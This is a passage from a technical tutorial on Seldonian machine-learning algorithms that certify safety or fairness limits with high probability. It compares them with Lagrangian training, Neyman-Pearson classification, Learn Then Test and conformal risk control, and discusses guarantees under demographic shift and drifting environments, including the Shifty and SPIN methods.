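The range of the scores explains most of this difference. Aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. If predictions stay in that range too, the difference between two people's prediction errors can lie anywhere from −12 to 12. Hoeffding's margin is then 24 times as wide as for a yes-or-no score, and shrinking it to 0.1 takes about 266,000 applicants. Student's t uses the actual spread of the errors, which is much smaller.

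*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* reports that all 30 candidates passed the safety test in an experiment with a small language model, 1,000 training records and δ at 10%. At 95% confidence, thirty trials cannot rule out a No Solution Found (NSF) rate of up to 9.5%.

With more data, the algorithm usually returns a solution more often, but in the UMass tutorial the rate levels off near 80%, even with samples of up to 65,536 records. The tutorial's algorithm doubles the margin during candidate selection, so the chosen line has one ordinary margin to spare in the safety test.

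As the data grow, this spare margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The chance differences between the candidate data and the safety data shrink at the same rate, so the probability of passing stays at about

Φ(1.28 / √(1 + 60/40)) = 79%

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, 1.28 corresponds to δ = 10%, and 60/40 is the ratio of safety data to candidate data. With an 80/20 split, the plateau would be about 72%. Tripling the margin during candidate selection instead of doubling it would raise the plateau to about 95%. The returned lines would be slightly less accurate, but the difference would disappear as the data grew.

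RobinHood is consistent, but UMass lists the tutorial algorithm's consistency as an open question. By this calculation, the algorithm is not consistent when the objective pulls the candidate toward a limit, because the return rate then stays below 1.

### Finding out why the algorithm returned nothing

An NSF can have three causes:

- *Too little data.* The candidate was acceptable, but the margin was too wide to show it.
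- *A poor candidate.* Better models existed, but the search missed them. The tutorial's optimizer, for instance, starts from a single point and could get stuck in a harder problem. The candidate may also have fit chance patterns in the candidate data.
- *An impossible constraint.* No available model satisfies it.

The output is the same in all three cases. UMass calls this an open problem and suggests that a future algorithm could estimate how much more data it needs or report that the constraints conflict.

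Until then, a user can look for the cause in the candidate data. The user can enter a larger number of safety records into the formula that predicts the test result. If the formula predicts that a candidate would pass with five times as many records, the problem is probably a lack of data. If searches from different starting points find clearly better candidates, the problem is probably the optimizer. If no model meets the limit even with a margin of zero, the constraint may be impossible, although a more flexible type of model might still satisfy it. These checks are only suggestive, because the search has already adapted to the same data.

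The UMass tutorial algorithm runs the safety test on its best candidate even when it predicts that the candidate will fail. A user could decide in advance to skip the test in such cases. Because the decision to skip depends only on the candidate data, the safety data could still be used to test a later candidate at the full δ.

Thomas and colleagues reject dropping the constraint and using ordinary regression when data are too scarce for any guarantee. They also consider a weaker requirement, under which a third party with the same data could not show with high confidence that the model discriminates too much. An algorithm could meet this requirement with any amount of data, but with only ten records, hardly anyone could prove that a model discriminates too much. They find the resulting guarantee unsatisfying.

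### How many of the returned models are unsafe?

δ limits the share of all runs that return an unsafe model, but it is often misread as a limit on the share of *returned* models that are unsafe.

Suppose 60% of the candidates that reach the safety test are unsafe, and each of these passes 5% of the time. Suppose also that data are scarce, so safe candidates pass only 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, 600 test an unsafe candidate and 30 of these return it. The other 400 test a safe candidate and 80 return it. An unsafe model is returned in 3% of all runs, which is within the guarantee. But 30 of the 110 returned models, or 27%, are unsafe.

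Descriptions of the guarantee can encourage the mistake. Weber and colleagues write that their algorithm returns a solution satisfying the constraints with probability at least 1 − δ. This is true only if NSF counts as a solution, since with little data the algorithm hardly ever returns a model. The proof in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* is more explicit, because it bounds the probability that a model is both unsafe and returned. Dividing by the return rate r gives a limit on the share of returned models that are unsafe:

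share ≤ δ / r

With δ at 5%, the limit is about 6% if the algorithm returns a model in 80% of runs, and 45% if it returns one in 11% of runs. If r is no larger than δ, the limit is at least 100% and therefore uninformative.

Lowering δ is a weak way to reduce the share of returned models that are unsafe. In the example, a δ of 1% would cut the pass rate of safe candidates from 20% to about 6%, and 19% of returned models would still be unsafe. Keeping δ at 5% and collecting four times as much safety data would raise that pass rate to about 49% and lower the unsafe share to 13%. Improving candidate selection would help even more. If only 20% of candidates were unsafe, the unsafe share of returned models would be 6% with no extra safety data.

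All these figures assume the worst case, in which every unsafe candidate is just over the limit. Candidates far over the limit pass much less often, and conservative bounds reduce mistakes further.

### Trying again with new data

The chance of returning an unsafe model also grows when a user reruns the algorithm on new data after an NSF. If every candidate is unsafe and has a 5% chance of passing the safety test, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts returns an unsafe model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and it approaches 100% as the user keeps trying.

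The same problem arises when a developer keeps updating a model already in use. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines rules for approving a series of updates to medical software. One rule compares each update with the currently approved version and allows it to be slightly worse. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can make the software ten points worse, even if every test result is correct. The paper calls this decline *bio-creep*. Another rule compares every update with the original version, which prevents the decline but does not require later updates to preserve earlier improvements. Both rules test at a fixed error level, so the probability of at least one wrong approval still grows with the number of tests.

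A user who plans at most ten attempts can set δ to 0.5% for each, which keeps the total at 5%. By Hoeffding's formula, each attempt then needs about 77% more records than a single attempt at 5%.

If the number of attempts is unknown, the user can spend δ in ever smaller amounts. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) does this for a system called Dejavu, which keeps training new policies and replaces the current one when a new policy passes its test. Counting from k = 0, the schedule releases the fraction

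1 / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

of the total error budget. These fractions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the first test has an error level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. This is cheaper than it looks, because the number of records depends only on the logarithm of the error level. The tenth test needs about 2.6 times as many records as a single test at 5%, and the hundredth about four times as many.

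Dejavu also recovers some of the error budget by adding a test's error level to the next test's level when a policy passes. In the basic form of this rule, a pass on the first test would raise the second test's level from 0.83% to 3.33%. The guarantee still holds because any policy that passes before the first mistake is safe, and an unsafe policy that fails uses up its test's error level. Each part of the budget can therefore go to at most one unsafe policy before a mistake occurs.

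*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies a lifetime limit to AI systems that carry out statistical tests. Developers, or the system itself, can propose any number of updates. A validator freezes each new version and tries it on newly simulated data in which the effect under study is absent. The probability of ever deploying a version with a false-positive rate above 4.52% is at most 0.5%. Even if such a version were wrong every time, the overall probability of a false positive in a later study would be at most

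0.0452 + 0.005 × (1 − 0.0452) = 5%

This combines a limit on harm with a failure probability, which is possible here because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The result is an average over possible validation runs, so a particular deployed version could still be much worse. The result also holds only if real studies resemble one of the simulated scenarios.

### Collecting data until the answer is clear

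Some betting bounds let a user keep a failed candidate and add safety records. Each of these bounds is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with one for each sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true value.

A simple way to build one is to divide δ among all possible sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of neural networks, gives each sample size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²) and applies Hoeffding's inequality at that level. The shares add up to δ. With δ at 5%, reaching a margin of 0.05 takes about 4,200 records, compared with 740 for an ordinary two-sided Hoeffding interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

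Neighboring sample sizes share most of their records, so giving each its own part of δ is wasteful. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin that depends on how many times the sample has doubled:

√(ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n))

This reaches 0.05 at about 1,200 records. (The printed formula narrows slightly too fast to hold at literally every sample size when the true rate is near 50%, but this would probably matter only in samples far larger than anyone would collect.)

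*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) notes that the size of each bet is the only free choice in a betting bound. A poor choice widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it, so a user could base the bets on an imperfect simulator and keep the same guarantee.

A confidence sequence can also help explain a failure. The test in *Chance-Constrained Inference* samples answers from a language model until the whole confidence interval for the hallucination rate lies on one side of the limit. It then certifies that the rate is either acceptable or too high. Until then, the user knows that there is not enough data. If the rate is exactly at the limit, the test may never stop, so the user also needs to set a maximum sample size. A verdict that the rate is too high applies only to the model tested, and another model might still satisfy the constraint.

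## How does this differ from penalties, Neyman-Pearson classification and conformal methods?

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that flags patients who may have a disease. It should be as accurate as possible while flagging at most 5% of healthy patients. The constraint function is g(θ) = FPR(θ) − 0.05, where FPR is the false-positive rate. With δ at 5%, a Seldonian algorithm has at most a 5% chance, over random draws of the data, of returning a classifier whose true FPR exceeds the limit. Some other methods guarantee the limit only on the training data, or only on average over many calibrated classifiers.

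### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The simplest alternative is to minimize a weighted sum:

error(θ) + λ × (FPR(θ) − 0.05)

The weight λ sets the penalty for a false positive. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that the right weight is unknown beforehand, so the user must try many weights and measure the harm each one produces, which uses data.

A *Lagrangian* method finds the weight automatically by treating training as a game. One player picks the model and tries to make the sum small. The other picks λ, which cannot be negative, and tries to make the sum large. After each round, the second player updates the weight:

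λ ← max(0, λ + η × (FPR − 0.05))

where η is a step size. If η is 10 and the current model has an FPR of 8%, λ rises by 0.3 and false positives become more expensive. If the FPR is 4%, λ falls by 0.1. The weight settles only when the FPR is exactly 5%, or when λ is 0 because the most accurate model already meets the limit.

With neural networks, the game may never converge to a single model. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2019) prove in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* that a random mixture of at most m + 1 models is then enough for m constraints. Each constraint applies to the mixture's average, so one of its models might flag 9% of healthy patients and another 1%.

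The larger problem is that the game pushes the FPR up to the limit on the training data, which are only a sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 records each and chose the lowest threshold for each that kept the sample FPR at or below 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. These classifiers could hardly overfit because they had just one adjustable number, and richer models do worse. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, finds that such classifiers exceed the FPR limit even on average, and offers one correction that keeps the FPR within the limit on average and another that does so with high probability.

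### What learning theory adds

Theorems about *generalization* limit how far performance on new data can fall short of performance on the training data. A crude version shows how they work. A linear classifier with 10 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2³²⁰ forms. If Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound cover all of them at once, then with 1,000 healthy patients in the training data the true FPR of every classifier is, with probability at least 95%, at most its training FPR plus

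√((320 ln 2 + ln 20) / 2000) = 0.335

A training FPR of 5% therefore guarantees only that the true FPR is below 39%, a margin of about 34 percentage points. For one classifier tested on fresh data, the margin would be 3.9 points. Reducing the 34-point margin to one point would take about 1.1 million healthy patients.

Published theorems are more refined but have the same form. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018), the work behind Fairlearn, proves that with high probability its method violates a fairness limit on new data by no more than a slack that shrinks as the data grow and is larger for richer families of models. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) proves that a problem learnable without constraints is also learnable with them, if the user accepts a small violation.

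*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter et al., 2019) comes closer to the Seldonian design. The player who picks the model uses one data set, and the player who picks λ uses another. The second data set affects the model only through λ, so the error in the constraint depends mainly on the number of constraints and much less on the richness of the model.

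Thomas and colleagues write that standard fairness-aware classifiers provide no probabilistic guarantee of fairness on unseen data. This is literally wrong about Fairlearn. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, credits it with a guarantee. But Thomas and colleagues are right about what a user gets in practice. The theorem covers only the user's limit plus a slack, and the slack may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Fairlearn also returns a model however little data it has, which is why it could break its limits in the grade experiments.

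A designer could subtract the slack from the limit before training and return nothing if no model met the stricter limit. That would be a Seldonian algorithm, but a very wasteful one, because it would need a bound that covers every possible model even though it uses only one model.

### Neyman-Pearson classification

*Neyman-Pearson classification*, named after a classic result on statistical tests, minimizes one type of error while keeping the other below a limit. This is the hospital's problem if accuracy means missing as few sick patients as possible.

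Tong and colleagues give a rule that works with any classifier that outputs a score:

1. Train the classifier without using n of the healthy patients.
2. Compute the scores of those n patients and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th score as the threshold, and flag a new patient whose score is higher.

It remains to choose k. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all healthy people exceed. The FPR is above 5% only if the threshold lies below q, and this happens only if at least k of the n held-out scores lie below q. Each score does so with probability 0.95, so the probability of an unsafe threshold is at most

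v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) 0.95ʲ 0.05ⁿ⁻ʲ

The rule uses the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, since a lower threshold catches more sick patients.

The safest choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest held-out score. In that case v(n) = 0.95ⁿ, and this has to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The hospital therefore needs at least 59 held-out healthy patients. By default, Tong and colleagues' algorithm uses half of the healthy patients for training, which brings the total to 118. (For a 10% limit with δ at 5% the minimum is 29, and for a 5% limit with δ at 10% it is 45. The paper prints these two numbers the wrong way round.)

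With 1,000 held-out patients, k is 962, so 38 of them score above the threshold. A safety test with the exact binomial bound has the same cutoff: it passes a classifier that flags 38 of 1,000 healthy patients and rejects one that flags 39. The sum v(k) is the binomial formula behind that bound, counting correct decisions instead of false positives. For continuous scores, the probability of an unsafe threshold is exactly v(k), which is 4.3% here, close to the permitted 5%.

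The rule also chooses its threshold on the same data used to certify it, which normally causes a multiple comparisons problem. It avoids the problem here because raising the threshold can never increase the FPR. All the unsafe thresholds therefore lie below q, so a single event covers every possible mistake. The Neyman-Pearson rule is better for this one task, since a standard Seldonian algorithm would pick the threshold on the candidate data, leave a margin, and sometimes fail the test anyway.

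Neyman-Pearson classification also never has to return No Solution Found once it has 59 patients, because a high enough threshold always meets the limit, but raising the threshold can miss more cases. Tong and colleagues applied the method to predicting state-led mass killings, where the error to be limited was failing to predict one. Only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. With 30 of those held out, the method cannot certify a miss rate below 7.4% at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues suggest 20% as a reasonable limit on the miss rate for a user who wants false alarms in at most 40% of the other cases.

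There may be no classifier that limits both types of error as much as a user wants. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) lets the classifier leave people undecided when it is uncertain about them. On data about whether criminal defendants reoffended, the rule of Tong and colleagues kept one error rate near its 25% limit, but the other was far above 25%. Rava and Gang's method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that both rates are at most 25% among the people it classifies. The guarantee does not cover the people left undecided, so a user also needs to know how many there are.

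### Learn Then Test

The order-statistic rule depends on harm falling steadily as the threshold rises. Many harms don't behave this way. For example, a gap between two groups' error rates can grow, shrink and grow again. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases by choosing a setting through a series of hypothesis tests.

The user trains a model as usual and lists the settings to consider, such as 1,001 possible thresholds. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the true harm exceeds the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing as little harm as the calibration data shows, or less, if the true harm were exactly at the limit. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is safe.

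The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ equally among the 1,001 tests. With this correction, a threshold in the hospital's problem could flag at most 24 of the 1,000 healthy patients, compared with 38 under the Neyman-Pearson rule.

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this loss. The user orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually starting with the most cautious, and tests each at the full δ until one fails. To accept any unsafe setting, the procedure must first accept the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. Testing thresholds from high to low in this way again gives the cutoff of 38. If the order is poor, testing may stop before it reaches good settings, but the guarantee still holds.

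With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting is safe, so the user can pick the most accurate one using the same calibration data. The method handles several limits by giving each setting the largest of its p-values. In an experiment with two limits on an image classifier and δ at 10%, one variant broke a limit in 10% of random data splits, the most that δ allows.

If no setting passes, Learn Then Test returns none. It therefore satisfies the definition of a Seldonian algorithm, although Angelopoulos and colleagues developed it from multiple testing. In practice, it adjusts only a few settings of a finished model, whereas candidate selection can take the constraint into account while training all the weights. If the finished model relies on exam scores that favor men, for example, there may be no setting that removes the gap without making the predictions useless.

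### Controlling the average

*Conformal* methods start from the idea that the next record is interchangeable with those in the calibration data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use it to choose a threshold with a very simple rule. For the hospital, it is the lowest threshold for which

(false positives + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

The extra 1 counts the next healthy patient as a false positive. If the hospital already knew that patient's score, it could choose the lowest threshold with a false-positive rate of at most 5% among all n + 1 patients. The new patient is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 scores, so the probability of being flagged would be at most 5%. Counting the new patient as a false positive, whatever the score, can only raise the threshold and so cannot increase that probability.

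The rule needs 19 healthy patients instead of 59, and with 1,000 it allows 49 false positives. But its guarantee covers only the *average* FPR over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The classifier the hospital gets has an FPR above 5% almost half the time.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | False positives allowed among 1,000 healthy patients | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
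|---|---|---|
| Meet the limit on the sample | 50 | 54% |
| Conformal risk control | 49 | 48% |
| Neyman-Pearson, or fixed-sequence testing | 38 | 4.3% |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,001 thresholds | 24 | 0.002% |

The violations under conformal risk control are usually small in this example. About one calibration set in twenty would give a true FPR above 6.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues report a similar pattern for a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. With a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed, the share missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must have exceeded 10%, though some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.

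Neither type of guarantee implies the other. If the average FPR is at most 5%, up to half of the trained classifiers could still have an FPR above 10%. A Seldonian guarantee that the FPR is at most 5% with 95% probability allows an average FPR of up to 9.75%, because the 5% of classifiers that exceed the limit could flag everybody. An average guarantee makes sense for a company that calibrates thousands of separate classifiers and cares about the total number of errors. A hospital that will use one classifier for years has more reason to want a high-probability guarantee.

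The proof behind conformal risk control fails if a more cautious setting can increase the harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct examples of this in which the expected harm comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Policy Control* extend the method to such harms. Both rely on *stability*, meaning that the chosen setting changes little when one calibration record changes.

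### Blending a new policy with a safe one

A safety test either passes a policy or rejects it. *Conformal Policy Control* instead moves a new policy toward an existing safe one until the estimated harm is acceptable. If π₀ is the safe policy and π₁ the new one, the blended policy takes action a with probability proportional to

min(π₁(a), β × π₀(a))

β then limits how much more common any action can be than under the safe policy. For example, suppose the safe policy takes three actions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the new policy takes them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Only the third action causes harm, and it does so 10% of the time, so the safe policy causes harm in 1% of cases and the new policy in 6%. With β = 4, the blend takes the actions 12.5%, 37.5% and 50% of the time and causes harm in 5% of cases.

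The harm rates are unknown in practice, so the algorithm estimates them by reweighting records from earlier policies. It starts with a small β, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises it until the estimated harm, plus an allowance for the next record, would exceed the limit. To carry out the blend without retraining the new policy, a program draws an action from that policy and sometimes rejects the action and draws again. In the example, it would reject the third action a third of the time.

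*Conformal Policy Control* proves that the expected harm is at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε

where B is the largest possible harm and ε measures how much β can change, in relative terms, when one record changes. With B = 1, τ = 5% and ε = 0.05, the bound is 9.75%, so instability can matter a great deal. The proof also requires that the starting policy really is safe, that the action probabilities are known, and that the situations the policy faces don't change. It applies to exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

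In the first test, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three regression data sets, and some records were off-limits. The method kept the rate of off-limits choices at its 20% limit, and the resulting predictions were sometimes more accurate than without control. In the second test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial protein design problem. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Control improved the best sequences found, but only with limits above 60%, which is far looser than most safety applications would allow.

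A related experiment filtered doubtful claims out of a language model's answers to medical questions. The paper's extension of conformal risk control kept the share of false claims below the limit and retained more true claims than Learn Then Test, partly because Learn Then Test gives a stronger guarantee that the limit holds with high probability rather than on average.

The paper says its method differs from Seldonian algorithms mainly in being able to make an unsafe model deployable, and it says Seldonian algorithms cannot regulate a model trained by a third party. This is true of the safety test alone in the sense that the test cannot repair a model that fails. The test can still certify a model that passes, so a hospital can run it on a purchased classifier, provided the seller didn't use the hospital's safety data.

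However, candidate selection could make the repair by choosing β using the candidate data, much as *High Confidence Policy Improvement* chose its mixtures. The safety test could then check the blended policy. The same blend would then have a high-probability guarantee, but it would require more data or a smaller β.

### Comparing and combining the methods

The table compares the guarantees for a limit of 5%. For *Conformal Policy Control*, the limit applies to the rate of harmful actions.

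| Method | What it guarantees | Randomness | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Nothing about the limit | None | None |
| Lagrangian training | True rate at most 5% plus a slack, with high probability | Training data | i.i.d. records, limited family of models, successful optimization |
| Neyman-Pearson rule | True rate at most 5%, with probability 1 − δ | Held-out healthy patients | i.i.d. healthy patients, harm falls as the threshold rises |
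| Learn Then Test | Every accepted setting at most 5%, with probability 1 − δ | Calibration data | Valid p-values, settings listed in advance |
| Seldonian algorithm | No returned model above 5%, with probability 1 − δ | All the data | Independent safety data, valid bound |
| Conformal risk control | Average rate at most 5% | Calibration data and next patient | Interchangeable records, harm falls as the threshold rises |
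| *Conformal Policy Control* | Average rate at most 5% plus a stability term | Recorded data and next action | Safe starting policy, known action probabilities |

A user can combine several of these methods, since the Seldonian guarantee holds however the candidate is selected. The hospital could train a classifier with a Lagrangian method that limits the gap in error rates between men and women. It could then set the threshold with the Neyman-Pearson rule on one group of held-out patients, and use a safety test on another group to check the gap at that threshold.

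## Does the guarantee survive a change in the population or the environment?

A Seldonian guarantee covers the population or environment that produced the safety data. If either changes after training, a model that passed the safety test can violate its safety constraint.

Suppose a model's false-positive rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B, and the user wants the overall rate to be at most 20%. Among the people who can be false positives, 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. The overall rate is

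0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

and the model is acceptable. If the proportions later change to 40% and 60%, the rate rises to 22% and the model breaks the limit, although it treats each person exactly as before. Collecting more of the old data would not reveal the problem, because the confidence bound would only settle closer to 12%.

This is a *demographic shift*, a change in the proportions of groups while behavior inside each group stays the same. One defense is to limit each group's rate separately. If both rates are at most 20%, the overall rate is too, whatever the proportions. The model above would fail this requirement because of group B. But separate limits need enough records from every group, and they don't help if the constraint compares one set of groups while the proportions of another set change.

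For example, suppose a model predicts a high income for 40% of white men, 20% of Black men and 10% of women of either race. If men make up half of each race, the racial gap in positive predictions is 10 percentage points. If men's share rises to 80% in each race, the gap grows to 16 points, even though the racial mix hasn't changed.

### Reweighting for a new mix of groups

Giguere and colleagues developed a family of algorithms called Shifty for this problem. The user names a *fairness attribute*, which defines the groups to compare (race, in the example), and a *demographic attribute*, whose proportions may change (sex). Shifty assumes that the shift does not change the joint distribution of features, true outcomes and the fairness attribute among people with the same value of the demographic attribute.

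Shifty has the usual candidate selection and safety test, but it multiplies each safety record's score by a weight. For a record from demographic group t, the weight is

ϕ(t) = (new share of group t) / (old share of group t)

Both shares refer only to people to whom the constraint applies, such as those with a negative outcome. In the first example, the weights are 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for group A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for group B. The weighted average is

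0.9 × 0.44 × 10% + 0.1 × 6 × 30% = 22%

which is the rate in the new population, computed entirely from old records. The proof is the one for importance sampling, with group shares in place of action probabilities.

A user usually knows each group's share of the whole new population, rather than its share of the people with negative outcomes. Shifty uses the old data to convert one to the other. If the new population is 40% group A and 60% group B, and half of A and three quarters of B have negative outcomes, then A makes up 31% of the people with negative outcomes and B 69%. The proof treats these converted shares as exact, although Shifty has to estimate them.

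When the user knows the new proportions, Shifty computes an upper bound on the weighted average and returns the model if the bound is within the limit. The version that Giguere and colleagues tested uses Student's t, so it is only quasi-Seldonian.

When the user knows only a range for each proportion, Shifty searches the ranges for the mix that gives the highest bound and tests that one. If the true mix lies within the ranges, its bound can't be higher than the one tested, so the guarantee still holds. Suppose the user expects group B's share among people with negative outcomes to be between 10% and 45%. The worst case is a false-positive rate of 19%, and the model can pass with enough data. If the range extends to 60%, the worst case is 22%, and more data makes the model more likely to fail.

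The weights also add noise. In the first example, estimating the new false-positive rate from the old records takes about six times as many records as estimating it from a sample of the new population.

### The census and student experiments

Giguere and colleagues first used the Adult data set, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The constraints limited the difference between Black and white people. The demographic shift changed the sex ratio, with one sex falling from 32% of the population to 15%. They ran 25 trials at each sample size, with δ set to 5%.

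Ordinary Seldonian algorithms returned models that were fair on the original population but often unfair after the shift. Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5% in every setting. It was as accurate as the ordinary Seldonian algorithms and needed only slightly more data to return a model consistently, probably because the shift was mild, with weights of roughly 0.5 and 1.3.

In a second set of trials, the researchers gave Shifty only a range for this sex's share of the population, 16% to 66%. For each model it returned, they then chose the mix within that range that made the model most unfair. Shifty's failure rate again stayed below 5%, while the ordinary Seldonian algorithms often failed.

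Giguere and colleagues repeated the experiments with the Brazilian student records, comparing men and women while the racial mix changed. The shift was extreme, with one racial group growing from 0.6% to 30% of students, a weight of about 50. They report that Shifty again stayed within its limit, but mostly returned NSF for three of the five fairness definitions. They attribute this to the strict tolerances they set for those definitions. The large weights may also have contributed. Every other method returned unfair models more than 5% of the time under those three definitions.

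The researchers created each shift by resampling a fixed data set so that it satisfied Shifty's assumption exactly. The experiments therefore test whether the statistical method works when that assumption holds, not how often real shifts satisfy it. With only 25 trials, even no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 11%.

### Two attempts to replicate Shifty

Two independent teams repeated the work for *ReScience C*, a journal that publishes replications. Both found that the fairness guarantee held, but each failed to confirm one of the paper's other claims.

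Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original code with small adjustments, which took 80 hours. They could not verify that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. They also found the accuracy comparison hard to interpret, because Shifty and its rivals used different types of classifiers and different search methods. Some settings in the code differed from those in the paper, and the first author had not answered the team's questions when Buchner and colleagues wrote their summary. (The paper also contradicts itself on one setting. It says it widened the census proportions by a factor of 0.25, but the ranges it lists correspond to 0.5.)

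Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, extended the original tests of Shifty to a new data set and a different classifier. Shifty never returned an unfair model in their tests, and it was about 3% less accurate than the other fairness methods. The original paper claims "no loss of accuracy" in its introduction but reports a "minor loss" in its results, and the 3% figure supports the latter. Agafonov and colleagues did not find enough evidence that more training data keeps Shifty from returning NSF.

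That last result matters most to a user, because the algorithm may return "No Solution Found" (NSF) no matter how large the sample is if the range of possible proportions is too wide.

### Forecasting a drifting environment

A treatment policy faces a different kind of change, because a patient's sensitivity to insulin may drift over months. Even a perfect estimate of the policy's past performance is then little help in predicting how it will do next month. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues present SPIN, an algorithm that tests a policy on its forecasted performance. SPIN is designed to choose a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, will do at least as well as the current one at a stated time in the future.

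SPIN judges a candidate policy in four steps:

1. For each past day, it uses importance weights to estimate how the candidate would have performed on that day.
2. It fits a curve to these daily estimates and extends the curve to the future date. The curve is a weighted sum of fixed functions of time, such as sine and cosine waves.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the forecast.
4. It does the same for the current policy, but with an upper bound, because that policy's future performance is unknown too. It switches policies only if the candidate's lower bound is higher than the current policy's upper bound. Each bound gets half of δ.

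The third step is hard because there is only one history to work from, and some days' estimates are much noisier than others. SPIN uses the *wild bootstrap*. It measures how far each day's estimate lies from the fitted curve, then flips a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of that deviation. Adding the resulting deviations back to the curve gives an alternative history, which is noisy on the same days as the real one because each deviation stays with its own day. SPIN makes a new forecast from this history, and repeating the process many times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance.

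No method could give such a guarantee if the environment could change arbitrarily. One option is to assume a limit on how fast the environment changes, but the resulting bound on changes in performance is very loose. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the transition probabilities change by a total of 0.001 per day. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound that would allow a policy's expected return to change by up to 9.9 per day. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so after three weeks the bound no longer excludes any possible return.

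SPIN assumes that every policy's performance over time follows the kind of curve it fits, plus independent noise that averages zero. An ordinary safety test is the special case in which the curve is flat. The assumption excludes sudden jumps, such as those caused by damage to a robot. SPIN also requires that the policy's actions don't cause the drift. Even under these assumptions, the bound approaches its stated confidence only as the number of past days grows, so SPIN is quasi-Seldonian.

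The researchers tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed with the seasons. The table compares it with a similar algorithm that has a safety test but assumes nothing changes. δ was 5%, and a violation means doing worse than the original policy.

| Speed of change | Violations, assuming no change | Violations, SPIN | Improvement, assuming no change | Improvement, SPIN |
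|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The algorithm that ignored change was least safe when change was slow. Fast changes made its estimates so noisy that it rarely reached the confidence needed to switch policies, whereas it did not detect slow changes. So a gradually changing environment is not a reason to dismiss the problem. SPIN's violation rate was slightly over 5% at the two higher speeds. Forecasting without SPIN's safety test led to violations in about 40% of cases.

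In a diabetes simulator with drifting insulin sensitivity, SPIN's violation rate also stayed near 5%, although the policies' performance did not follow the assumed curves exactly. A user can check how well the curves fit the past, but the forecast depends on the pattern continuing, which no test of past data can show.

### When the user knows only the size of the shift

Shifty needs to know which proportions may change, and SPIN needs a pattern over time. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, ask how unfair a given classifier could become if the user knows only a limit on how much each group changes. Their bounds have the form

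new violation ≤ old violation + sensitivity × size of the shift

Unlike Shifty, they allow for changes *inside* groups. They cover two kinds.

In a *covariate shift*, the features of people in a group change, but people with the same features still have the same outcomes on average. Let ω be the ratio of a feature combination's new frequency in the group to its old one. The gap in positive rates can then grow by at most

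√(PR(A) × (1 − PR(A)) × Var(ω) in A) + √(PR(B) × (1 − PR(B)) × Var(ω) in B)

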